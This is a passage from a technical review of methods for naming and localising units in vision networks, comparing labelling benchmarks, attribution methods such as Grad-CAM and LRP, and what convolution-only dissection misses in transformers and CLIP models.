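Dorszewski and colleagues used the original code with minor changes, so their labels probably come from the class token too. Raghu and colleagues found that this token changes little in the first half of the network. If the class token holds only a rough average of the image in early layers, it might respond to overall colour even if the patch tokens already hold more detail. Repeating the analysis with the mean over patch tokens would show whether this affects the labels.

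The cut-off also can't show whether some layers are easier to label than others, because it is based on each layer's own mean, so a similar number of units pass it in every layer. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a fixed cut-off would have given DINOv2 more concepts but left the findings on categories and fine-tuning unchanged.

The blood-cell result is the hardest to interpret, because the labels still came from everyday photographs and common English words. A unit that had learned to recognise a particular type of cell was unlikely to get the right name. It might be labelled "purple" instead, which would count as a shift towards colours.

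### Stripes or zebras

When two things usually appear together, whole images may not show which of them a unit responds to. Oikarinen and Weng give examples from the first layer of a ResNet-152, where CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. Human annotators made the second mistake as well. The method also completely missed a unit in that layer that responded to white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng say the method's main limitation is that it does not use spatial information.

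These labels are also too abstract for the units, since a first-layer filter can't recognise a zebra. A map of the unit's activity would often prevent this mistake by showing activity on the stripes of a shirt or a pedestrian crossing, but none on the zebra's legs or ears.

If "stove" and "cabinet" appear in exactly the same images, INVERT gives the two concepts the same AUC for every unit, and no further calculation on those images can separate them. CLIP-Dissect may still prefer one of the words, but only because CLIP scores it as a better match for the images, which is not evidence about the unit.

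Adding images of new concepts can correct a label when a better formula can't. When limited to ImageNet's own concepts, INVERT labelled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that the unit responded to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This approach works well if someone already suspects what the unit responds to.

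Pixel labels and image labels can lead to different names even in convolutional layers, where both are available. Bykov and colleagues compared them on networks trained to recognise scenes:

| Layer | Label chosen by | Mean IoU | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | Network Dissection | 0.058 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | INVERT | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-18, layer 3 | Network Dissection | 0.012 | 0.55 |
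| ResNet-18, layer 3 | INVERT | 0.001 | 0.88 |

In layer 3, Network Dissection's labels, the concepts that overlapped most with the units' maps, were almost useless for predicting which images had a high average response. INVERT's labels did predict the average response but had almost no overlap with the maps. Neither set of labels is good in this layer, because Network Dissection's IoU is well below its own cut-off of 0.04 and INVERT may have picked rare concepts that scored well by chance.

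### Dependence on CLIP

CLIP-Dissect can only give names that CLIP can relate to images, and CLIP is itself hard to interpret. In one test, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of a ResNet-50 using images from CIFAR-100, a dataset that contains no dogs or birds. The method still found the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird units. A label can therefore name something that wasn't in any of the images. Evidently, CLIP's similarity scores for a word such as "heron" followed the unit's activations even across pictures of other things. The method can also give a wrong name with high confidence, and nobody could check that name against the images.

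Specialised subjects are a bigger problem. Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may not work on astronomical images, for example, and suggest replacing CLIP with a similar model trained for the subject. *Mammo-CLIP-Dissect* (2025) applies this idea to mammograms, which Wu and colleagues had studied by dissecting only convolutional layers. INVERT doesn't use CLIP, but it needs labelled images.

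### Benchmarks for unit labels

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) test a label by having an image generator make 50 pictures from it and checking whether the unit responds more strongly to these pictures than to ordinary photographs. The main score is again the AUC. To check the method, they gave output units their true class names, which scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names, which scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

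They then labelled 50 randomly chosen hidden units near the end of each of six networks. MILAN, which describes units in free text, was the third method compared.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
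| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The best score for the DINO transformer is as high as for most of the ResNets, so these results don't suggest that transformer units are generally harder to name. But the choice of method matters more for the two transformers. INVERT chooses its labels from ImageNet's categories, which may suit DINO's units poorly because DINO learned without class labels. MILAN scores poorly partly because the benchmark relies on an image generator, which can't produce specific images from a description like "similar patterns". INVERT also has an advantage because it picks its labels by AUC.

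In a ResNet-18, every method Kopf and colleagues tried produced labels that scored worse in lower layers. Oikarinen and Weng's raters had found the first layer easiest to label, but the two results don't conflict, because Kopf and colleagues' test began after that layer. The results are reason for some caution about the early and middle blocks in Dorszewski and colleagues' study.

CoSy can give a wrong label a high score. If a unit detects stripes, generated pictures of zebras will activate it strongly, so the label "zebra" will score well. Both of CoSy's scores, AUC and the difference in mean activation, also failed at least one of the tests Oikarinen and colleagues ran with deleted or added labels.

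AUC can stay almost the same when many of a concept's labels are missing. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images contain a concept, and a unit's AUC for it is 0.95. If half the concept's labels are deleted at random, the 25 images that keep their labels still rank as high on average. The other 25 are now counted with the 49,950 images without the concept, where they make almost no difference, so the AUC stays at about 0.95. If the unit's active images had matched the concept well, their IoU with it would fall by about half. AUC therefore doesn't distinguish a concept from a small part of it, which helps explain why INVERT tends to select narrow labels unless someone sets a minimum size.

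Showing raters only the most activating images has the opposite weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only how many of those images contain the concept. If a unit responds only to pets, "animal" fits its top images as well as "pet". The human ratings of CLIP-Dissect have this flaw, so they can't show how many of its labels are too broad.

Top images also represent only a small part of what a unit does. When Oikarinen and Weng looked further down the ranking, labels fitted images from the top 0.1%, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* tested labels by using them to predict a unit's activity, and labels from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all did poorly. The paper's own method, which describes a unit by several concepts at once, scored more than three times as high, partly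 because some units have other roles that don't appear among their strongest responses.

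## Finding the image region behind a unit that has no map

A unit with one value per image still depends on some pixels more than others, but its output doesn't show which. Several methods trace the value back to the image to produce an attribution map, which shows how much each image region contributes to that value.

### Covering one region at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, covers a region $r$ of the image $x$, runs the network again and records how far the unit's value $y$ falls:

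$$D(r) = y(x) - y(x_{\setminus r})$$

Suppose a unit has the value 10 on an image divided into nine cells. The left grid gives its value after covering each cell in turn, and the right grid gives the fall:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & 9 \\ 4 & 2 & 10 \\ 10 & 10 & 12 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 6 & 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The unit depends mainly on the middle cell and the one to its left. Covering the bottom right cell raises the value, so something there was suppressing the unit. The calculation uses only the image and the unit's value, so it works equally well for a convolutional channel, a fully connected unit or a coordinate of the class token.

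*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* measured receptive fields this way, with squares 3 pixels apart, which made about 5,000 altered copies of each image. To get one receptive field per unit, the researchers centred the maps from different images on the place where the unit was most active and averaged them. In the last pooling layer of their scene network, the fields were about 72 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical 195. The researchers reported no fields for the fully connected layers. Covering squares would have produced maps for those units too, but the maps could not have been centred, because the units have no place where they are most active, so each image would have needed a separate map.

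Occlusion is slow. The nine-cell example takes ten forward passes, covering each patch of a ViT-B/16 in turn takes 197, and covering 5,000 squares on each of 100 images takes half a million. However, each pass gives the values of all units, so mapping a whole layer takes no more passes than mapping one unit on the same images.

The method can also mislead when two regions matter together. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two signals, one from each wheel of a bicycle, and both signals are 10. Covering either wheel changes nothing, so both wheels score 0. If the unit outputs the smaller signal instead, covering either wheel drops the output to 0, so both wheels score 10. The scores add up to 0 in the first case and 20 in the second, although the unit's output for the uncovered image is 10 in both.

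The cover can also affect the unit. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes a common version of the method that slides a grey window over the image. A unit that responds to grey rectangles would get a misleading map, because the window itself would activate it.

### Borrowing an earlier layer's map

Gradients are much cheaper, since they need only one forward pass and one backward pass per target. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps $A^k$ of a convolutional layer and weights each by its average effect on the target $y$:

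$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of grid positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The target is usually a class score, but Selvaraju and colleagues note that it can be any differentiable activation. It can therefore be a fully connected unit, if that unit comes after the layer that supplies the maps. The convolutional layer provides the grid and its spatial correspondence to the image, and the gradient only determines how to combine the channels.

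For VGG-16's first fully connected layer, fc6, there is an even simpler method. Each unit adds up weighted inputs from a 7 × 7 grid, so one can stop before adding across positions:

$$m_k(i,j) = \sum_c W_k(i,j,c)\,x_c(i,j), \qquad b_k + \sum_{i,j} m_k(i,j) = \text{the unit's value before } \varphi$$

The 49 numbers $m_k(i,j)$ are the exact contributions of each position to the unit's weighted sum, so they already form a map for the unit. This map locates the contributions only approximately in the image, because each of the 49 inputs has a large receptive field.

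Grad-CAM can give a worse map for the same unit because it averages the gradient over positions. Suppose a 2 × 2 grid has one wheel channel, with the value 4 at the lower left and the upper right. The unit has a weight of 1 at the lower left and 0 elsewhere, so its value of 4 comes entirely from the lower left. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.25 and gives both wheels a score of 1, even though the upper-right wheel has no effect on the unit's value.

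The approximation still works reasonably well for class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an ordinary VGG-16, whose class scores come out of three fully connected layers, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects. The top-1 localisation error was 56.5%, slightly better than the 57.2% for class activation mapping, which required replacing those layers and retraining. This is good evidence that an output without a spatial grid can be traced to an image region. But the test covered only trained class outputs, not hidden fully connected units.

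### Units on the class token

In a transformer, choosing the wrong layer gives an empty map. If the classifier reads only the class token $t_0^L$ after the last block $L$, then for every patch token $p$

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial t_p^L} = 0$$

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that Grad-CAM on the last block's output gets zero gradients everywhere except at the class token. The patch tokens entering that block can have nonzero gradients, because its attention layer copies information from them into the class token. Likewise, the latest patch tokens that can affect a class-token unit in any block are the ones entering that block.

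Papers don't always make clear whether they apply Grad-CAM to a block's input or its output. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) says it applies Grad-CAM to the patch tokens from the final encoder block, which could mean either.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) find image regions for features that a sparse autoencoder has learned from the final class token. They compute the gradient of each feature with respect to each patch token in the second-to-last layer. The feature's region is the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient length.

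Tracing a unit's value back only to an earlier layer assumes that the layer's patch tokens still correspond to their patches, which is doubtful in the late blocks of some networks. Occlusion avoids this assumption because it changes the image itself. Methods that trace the value back to the input also avoid it.

### Attention rollout and relevance

Attention weights look like a ready-made map, but the last layer's weights show only which tokens the class token drew on, not where those tokens got their information. A token can also receive a lot of attention without affecting the prediction, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) warns. Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addresses the first problem by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers:

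$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \tilde A_l = A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}$$

$W_l$ holds the attention weights averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each token that passes through unchanged. Suppose that in layer 1 the class token attends only to itself, while patch 1 places 80% of its attention on patch 2 and the rest on itself. In layer 2, the class token attends only to patch 1. The raw weights of layer 2 assign all the weight to patch 1. Rollout assigns 0.3 to patch 1, 0.2 to patch 2 and 0.5 to the class token itself.

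In a small text model, rollout's scores for the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. But rollout isn't computed for a particular target, so it gives the same map for every class and, within a given layer, the same map for every unit on the class token. Since it can't distinguish these units, it can't help name them.

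Chefer and colleagues solve this by bringing in the target. They start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen output and pass it backwards, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions. They then combine each attention layer's relevance $R_b$ with the gradient of the target:

$$\bar A_b = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_b \odot R_b)^+\big]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $+$ sets negative values to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. Multiplying these matrices together across the blocks and reading the class token's row gives one score per patch. Replacing the class score with a unit's value would give a map for that unit.

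They tested the maps on a ViT-Base in two ways. First, they removed pixels from most to least relevant and averaged the network's accuracy over the removals, so a good map should give a low average. Then they compared the maps with object masks.

| Method | Map depends on the target | Accuracy as relevant pixels go | Mean IoU with object masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | yes | 17.03% | 61.95% |
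| Attention rollout | no | 20.05% | 55.42% |
| Raw attention, last block | no | 23.99% | 46.37% |
| Grad-CAM | yes | 34.06% | 40.82% |

Rollout did fairly well here, probably because many ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map of what the network attends to will often highlight that object.

Newer relevance methods try to make the map add up to the value it explains. This property is called conservation: the relevance in every layer must sum to $y$. In a linear layer without a constant, input $j$ gets its share of each output $i$'s relevance:

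$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\,R_i$$

For an fc6 unit, this rule gives the exact contributions $m_k(i,j)$, apart from the constant.

Attention needs further rules. AttnLRP, a widely used method from 2024, splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values they multiply, and passes it through normalisation layers unchanged. For the softmax, which turns scores $x_i$ into attention weights $s_i$, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the rule from the gradient multiplied by the input:

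$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

A simpler variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. As *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains, no relevance then passes through the weights, so the softmax rule isn't needed.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends this variant to transformers whose grids shrink or whose attention is restricted to windows. It sorts a network's operations into four kinds (linear maps, products of two inputs, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement) and gives each kind one rule that conserves relevance. AttnLRP has no rules for some layers in these networks. Filling these gaps with ordinary gradients in five of the networks made the relevance either fall to exactly zero or grow several times too large. The maps still passed localisation tests, because those tests depend only on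 where a map is highest.

### Where a unit is active and what it depends on

An activation map shows where a unit is active, while an attribution map shows which pixels its value depends on. The two can differ even when a unit has a spatial grid of activations.

Suppose attention has mixed the signals from two patches, $e_1 = 1$ and $e_2 = 10$. A unit's value is $0.1e_1 + 0.9e_2 = 9.1$ at patch 1 and $0.5e_2 = 5$ at patch 2. The activation map peaks at patch 1, so Network Dissection would compare the concept with that patch, even though 9.0 of the 9.1 comes from patch 2.

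Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found autoencoder features in a CLIP ViT-L/14 that were most active away from the image region that caused the activity. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but AttnLRP traced that activity to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face, so naming it after the floor or the pills alone would be wrong.

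The team checked the first 100 features of each layer by eye. Before layer 9, they found few features with misplaced activity, and that activity was always on the class token. The share of such features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The judgements were subjective and the first 100 features aren't a random sample, but the result suggests that activation maps are in the right place for most features, even late in this network.

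The team also ran insertion tests, which add patches to a blank image in order of importance and measure how quickly the feature's value recovers. The value recovered faster when patches were ordered by attribution than by activation, though only modestly so for features whose activity was already in the right place. AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, a sampling method. These tests are the most relevant here because they targeted internal features rather than class scores.

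*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, computes attribution maps for class-token features, which have no activation map. The attribution maps for one such feature covered green areas across the whole scene, and the team named it "Green Image". Another feature, "Three", is on patch tokens in layer 22. It was active at seemingly arbitrary places, which would hardly have suggested its name, but its attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

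Knowing the right region may still not be enough to tell what a feature encodes. Gu and colleagues show that two features can be active on nearly the same images and patches while one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. They strengthen or weaken a feature and turn the altered patch tokens back into a picture to see what changes. In a test on bird photographs, GPT-5.6-Terra had to predict which of two similar images would activate a DINOv3 patch feature more. It was right 73.0% of the time after seeing images with high and low activation. Adding the altered pictures helped slightly with these fine distinctions, raising accuracy to 74.8%, but on ImageNet it lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%.

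### Why the tests disagree

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven methods on ImageNet class scores. The paper's own method, GradSkip, resembles rollout but gives more weight to important heads. It also uses gradients to set how much relevance passes through attention, whereas rollout always uses half. The table shows results for ViT-Base, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour. The first score is the insertion test result minus the deletion test result, and the second is the share of images in which the map's highest point lies on the object.

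| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Highest point on object | Cost per map, GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.37 | 0.805 | 85 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 0.753 | 140,927 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.768 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.484 | 67 |

RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times, so it takes about 2,000 times as much computation as AttnLRP. Finer-CAM, a refinement of Grad-CAM, outperforms the method of Chefer and colleagues, which had easily outperformed Grad-CAM in their own tests. GradSkip performs only slightly better than MUTEX, and Buratti and colleagues chose GradSkip's settings using ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images.

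AttnLRP's poor result may not contradict Han and colleagues, who tested it on autoencoder features in a different network and against only three other attribution methods. The method that works best for class scores may also not be the best for features. Testing GradSkip and Finer-CAM on internal features would be more informative than another comparison on class scores.

The tests are also unreliable. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine ways of filling in removed pixels, using 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer. The deletion test's ranking of methods depended so much on the filling that the researchers consider it unreliable, and the insertion test was only somewhat more stable. Testing whether a method locates the object is no more reliable. The HiLRP team found that using the same blob in the middle of every image did about as well as possible on pictures of large, centred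 objects.

In the benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, rankings from convolutional networks also didn't reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best on most networks when judged by boxes around objects, but testing with pixel-level masks showed that much of this advantage came from the box test being too easy. *HiLRP* reports that on EfficientViT, which uses a different form of attention, Grad-CAM's highest point landed on the object less often than a random point would have.

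### Attribution maps in an IoU score

The usual steps of dissection are easy to apply to an attribution map, and Chefer and colleagues did much the same with class scores in their second test. The resulting IoU is useful, but attribution maps can't simply replace activation maps, for several reasons.

The first is scale. Dissection uses one threshold for all images, so images on which the unit is inactive contribute nothing to the mask. Many attribution maps lose the information about how strongly the unit responds. If each map is scaled to the same total, an image where the unit's value is 0.1 gets as much mask as one where it is 10. A conserving method that starts from the unit's own value keeps the scale. For other methods, one can limit the maps to the 300 Broden images that activate the unit most, the same images a constant map would cover.

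Using an attribution map also changes what the score measures. A unit may be active over a whole dog but depend mostly on the dog's face, so it would be named "dog" from an activation map and "head" from an attribution map. GradSkip's maps, for example, tend to mark only the most informative parts of large objects. In other cases the attribution map will include context, such as the runway that helps to activate an airplane unit. Neither name is wrong, but one describes where the unit is active and the other describes what it depends on, so a table that mixed the two scores would be misleading.

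The name can also depend on the attribution method. On the same network and images, the highest point of the map lay on the object 87% of the time with GradSkip and 48% with AttnLRP. Anyone who publishes such scores should name the method and check the results with a second one. Comparing each unit's map with that of a random unit from the same layer on the same image would also help. If the two look alike, the map reflects the image or the network in general and is weak evidence about the unit.

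The computation is manageable if the number of backward passes is limited. A single forward pass gives every unit's activation map for an image, but a gradient or relevance map needs a separate backward pass for each unit and image. For fc6's 4,096 units and all of Broden, that would take about 246 million backward passes. Limiting each unit to its top 300 images cuts this to 1.2 million, and fc6 doesn't need any because its exact contributions can be computed directly from the weights.

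With these precautions, an attribution map, unlike a constant map, can show which object a kitchen unit depends on. VGG-16's last convolutional layer would be a good place to try this first, because its units also have activation maps. If the two kinds of map gave most of those units the same or closely related names, we would have more reason to trust the names attribution gives units in fc6.

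## What a convolution-only analysis misses

Researchers who leave out fc6 because its units have no activation maps are choosing layers to suit their tool. In VGG-16, the 13 convolutional layers have 4,224 channels in total, while the two hidden fully connected layers have 4,096 units each. So when Bau and colleagues dissected every convolutional layer in 2020, they covered only about a third of the network's hidden units. The fully connected layers also hold about 89% of the network's weights.

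These layers combine evidence from the whole image into a decision. Suppose three convolutional units give $s$, $m$ and $h$, which are 1 if the image shows snow, mountains or houses and 0 if it doesn't. A fully connected unit could compute

$$y = \max(0,\; s + m + h - 2)$$

which is 1 only if all three are present. The maps of the three units would show where the snow, mountains and houses are, but not that the network needs all of them. Bau and colleagues' removal experiments can't settle this either. Accuracy on ski resorts fell when they removed the snow, mountain, house and tree units, but it could have fallen whether the later layers add up the evidence or require several pieces at once.

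Restricting the analysis to convolutional layers leaves out much less of a ResNet. Each class score is a weighted sum of the average activations of the last convolutional layer's channels, so the weights show how the final layer combines them.

### Predictions that bypass the patches

A vision transformer can have good patch maps and still base its output mostly on other tokens. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this on four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They changed only the last attention layer, so that the class token took information either from patch tokens alone or from registers alone. They compared each result with the normal output using CKA.

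In the two smaller models, the patch-only output matched the normal one almost perfectly. The match got worse as the models grew, and in the largest one the register-only output was closer to normal. In that model, the class token drew mainly on patches for some images and hardly at all for others.

In another test, Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the normal output, using one image per ImageNet class, and applied it to the restricted outputs. It did poorly on the patch-only output of the two larger models, and they conclude that these models don't extract class information from the patches at this stage. The CKA result is better evidence for this conclusion, because a classifier can fail on outputs unlike those it was trained on even if they contain class information. Training a second classifier on the patch-only output would show whether that output contains class information.

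Models without registers can also bypass the patches. In the largest DINOv2 without registers, the class token's previous vector, which passes through the attention layer unchanged, contributed far more than the patches did. By the second-to-last layer, the class token was already close to its final value. A similar bypass made the deletion score on ViT-B/16 uninformative.

Registers clean up DINOv2's patch maps, but in the largest model, dissecting the last block would describe patch tokens that the output barely uses. Maps from earlier blocks may still matter, because a register starts with the same value for every image, so any information it holds about an image must have come from the patches. Before dissecting a late block, researchers could repeat the patch-only run, which needs no training.

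### Features for death, music and "many"

Some units respond to things that have no particular place in an image. Ghiasi and colleagues found several in a CLIP transformer that they didn't see in transformers trained only as classifiers. For one unit in layer 10, the image generated to activate it resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. The team linked this unit to morbidity. Another responded to speakers, a record player and a performer, which have little in common except music. Others seemed to detect views from above, many copies of the same object, or several pictures side by side, as in "before and after" images. These are selected examples, and the team doesn't say how common such units are.

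Goh, Olah and colleagues had already found similar units in CLIP networks built on ResNets (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". In their sample of 50 units, 76% were interpretable, and another 18% responded to several unrelated things that were each interpretable.

A convolution-only analysis would include these units, since they are in the last convolutional layer, but its concept masks could lead it to mislabel them. Suppose a music unit's mask exactly covers all the speakers, guitars, pianos, record players and disco balls in a dataset, and each kind of object takes up the same total area. The unit's IoU with any one of them is 0.20, well above the cut-off of 0.04, so dissection might call it a speaker detector. Joining all five concepts with OR would raise the IoU to 1,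 but someone would still have to recognise that the list amounts to "music".

The concept "from above" needs a label that covers the whole image, like Broden's scene labels. So does "many", because a mask around the people in a crowd can't distinguish a crowd unit from a person unit. For these concepts, as for scenes, a segmentation score works only as a whole-image score, which doesn't need a map. Requiring maps gains nothing here and rules out layers where such concepts may be common.

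*Mammo-CLIP-Dissect* points out that high breast density is a property of tissue across the breast, so methods that highlight pixels struggle to show it.

Dissecting units in more layers still won't find every concept. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team found no unit for the city. The city also didn't seem to be represented by a combination of units such as "California" and "city". The team believes that the network encodes it either as a direction in activation space, which a sparse autoencoder might find, or in some more complex form.

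### What attention heads add

A unit's map shows its value at each position but not how the network combines positions. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every patch that shows a person and to one neutral token, and no weight to anything else. With $n$ such patches, the share of the head's output that comes from those patches is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.50 for one, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. A person unit could have the same value on each of those patches in all three cases, so the number of patches would be reflected only after the head combines them.

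This is just one way a head could count, but some heads do seem to specialise in counting. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split CLIP's output into the parts that each layer adds directly. Leaving aside normalisation, the attention layers' part is

$$\sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

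where $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it for the class token, and $W^{l,h}$ is the head's learned matrix. $P$ maps the result into the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, so each term can be compared with a sentence.

The algorithm describes each attention head by choosing from 3,498 candidate sentences. It picks the sentence whose direction explains the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction, and repeats. One head's list included "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen". Some other heads specialised in colours, shapes, letters or places, and some had no clear role.

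The team tested the descriptions on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the background can mislead a classifier about the type of bird. They replaced the direct contributions of heads labelled for location with their averages. In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. So the labels were useful, although about ten points of the gain may have had little connection to them. The gain was smaller in ViT-H/14, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

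Analysing only units would leave out most of the direct contributions to CLIP's output. Replacing the direct contributions of all feed-forward layers with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14 and from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B/16. Most of the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers. Feed-forward units also change the tokens that later attention heads process, and the experiment left that influence in place, so it doesn't show that these units are unimportant.

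Attention heads can also produce maps. Adding up the terms for each token $i$ and comparing each sum with a sentence gives a map of the image for that sentence. On ImageNet photographs with object masks, these maps reached a mean IoU of 54.50%, compared with 47.47% for Chefer and colleagues' method.

Some networks called convolutional also contain attention. In CLIP's ResNets, an attention layer produces the final output. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that this layer has too few heads for the concepts CLIP learns, so each head mixes several. The paper therefore splits the output into contributions from pairs of one unit and one head. Dissecting only the convolutional layers would miss these combinations.

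### Influential units in each layer

Activity is also an imperfect guide to which units matter. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked for a "path" of one hidden feed-forward unit per layer that together has a large effect on the prediction. If $F$ is the probability of the correct class and $\bar w_n$ is the normal value of the chosen unit in layer $n$, a path through $N$ layers has the score

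$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar w_1, \dots, \alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

The integral scales all the chosen units together from zero to their normal values. The search starts at the first layer and adds whichever unit gives the highest score at each step.

This score multiplies each unit's value by every unit's gradient, so it doesn't measure how much of the probability the path accounts for. A probability can't change by more than 1, but the score averages 1.0086 for ViT-L/32. The removal test is easier to interpret. For each image, the team set the chosen units to zero and measured the change in accuracy.

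| Network | Removing the most active unit per layer | Removing the chosen path |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07% | −2.40% |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15% | −3.81% |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16% | −5.28% |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80% | −26.50% |

In ViT-B/16, the path contains only 12 of 36,864 hidden feed-forward units, and a convolution-only analysis would examine none of them. The comparison with the most active units favours the path, because the search uses the correct label of every image and choosing by activity doesn't. Still, removing the most active units had almost no effect in three of the four networks, so a unit can evidently be very active without mattering much to the prediction. This is a reason not to treat the most active units as the most important, though it doesn't make the names from dissection wrong.

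### Why unit counts can't rank architectures

Bau and colleagues ranked convolutional networks by their number of unique detectors. If that ranking were extended to other architectures but still covered only convolutional layers, it would mostly reflect how much of each network is convolutional. For ViT-B/16, the table counts the hidden feed-forward units as well as the 768 outputs of the patch step, which is equivalent to a convolution.

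| Network | Hidden units | In convolutional layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9,568 | 1,376 | 14% |
| VGG-16 | 12,416 | 4,224 | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | 26,560 | 26,560 | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | 37,632 | 768 | 2% |

ViT-B/16 would score badly even if all its feed-forward units were perfect detectors. Dividing by the number of eligible units doesn't fix this, because ViT-B/16's eligible units all come from the first step, which processes one patch at a time, while ResNet-50's come from the whole network.

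Even among transformers, whether larger models are easier to interpret depends on which parts one examines. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) labelled the attention heads of six models and found that larger models were generally easier to interpret. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern in feed-forward units, but only in those with a match in other networks.

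Researchers can compare architectures without counting units. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li searched for the smallest sets of image patches that keep at least 90% of a network's confidence in its prediction. They then removed patches from these sets one at a time to see how quickly confidence fell. Traditional convolutional networks could reach high confidence from only a few patches, and any of several combinations was enough. ConvNeXt and most transformers combined evidence from more patches and lost confidence more gradually.

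The most important cause of this behaviour was the type of normalisation, the step that rescales values between layers, rather than the choice between convolution and attention. Dividing networks by whether they are convolutional therefore isn't the most informative approach for this behaviour. But the method doesn't identify which concepts the networks use, so it doesn't replace dissection.

### Current practice in medical imaging

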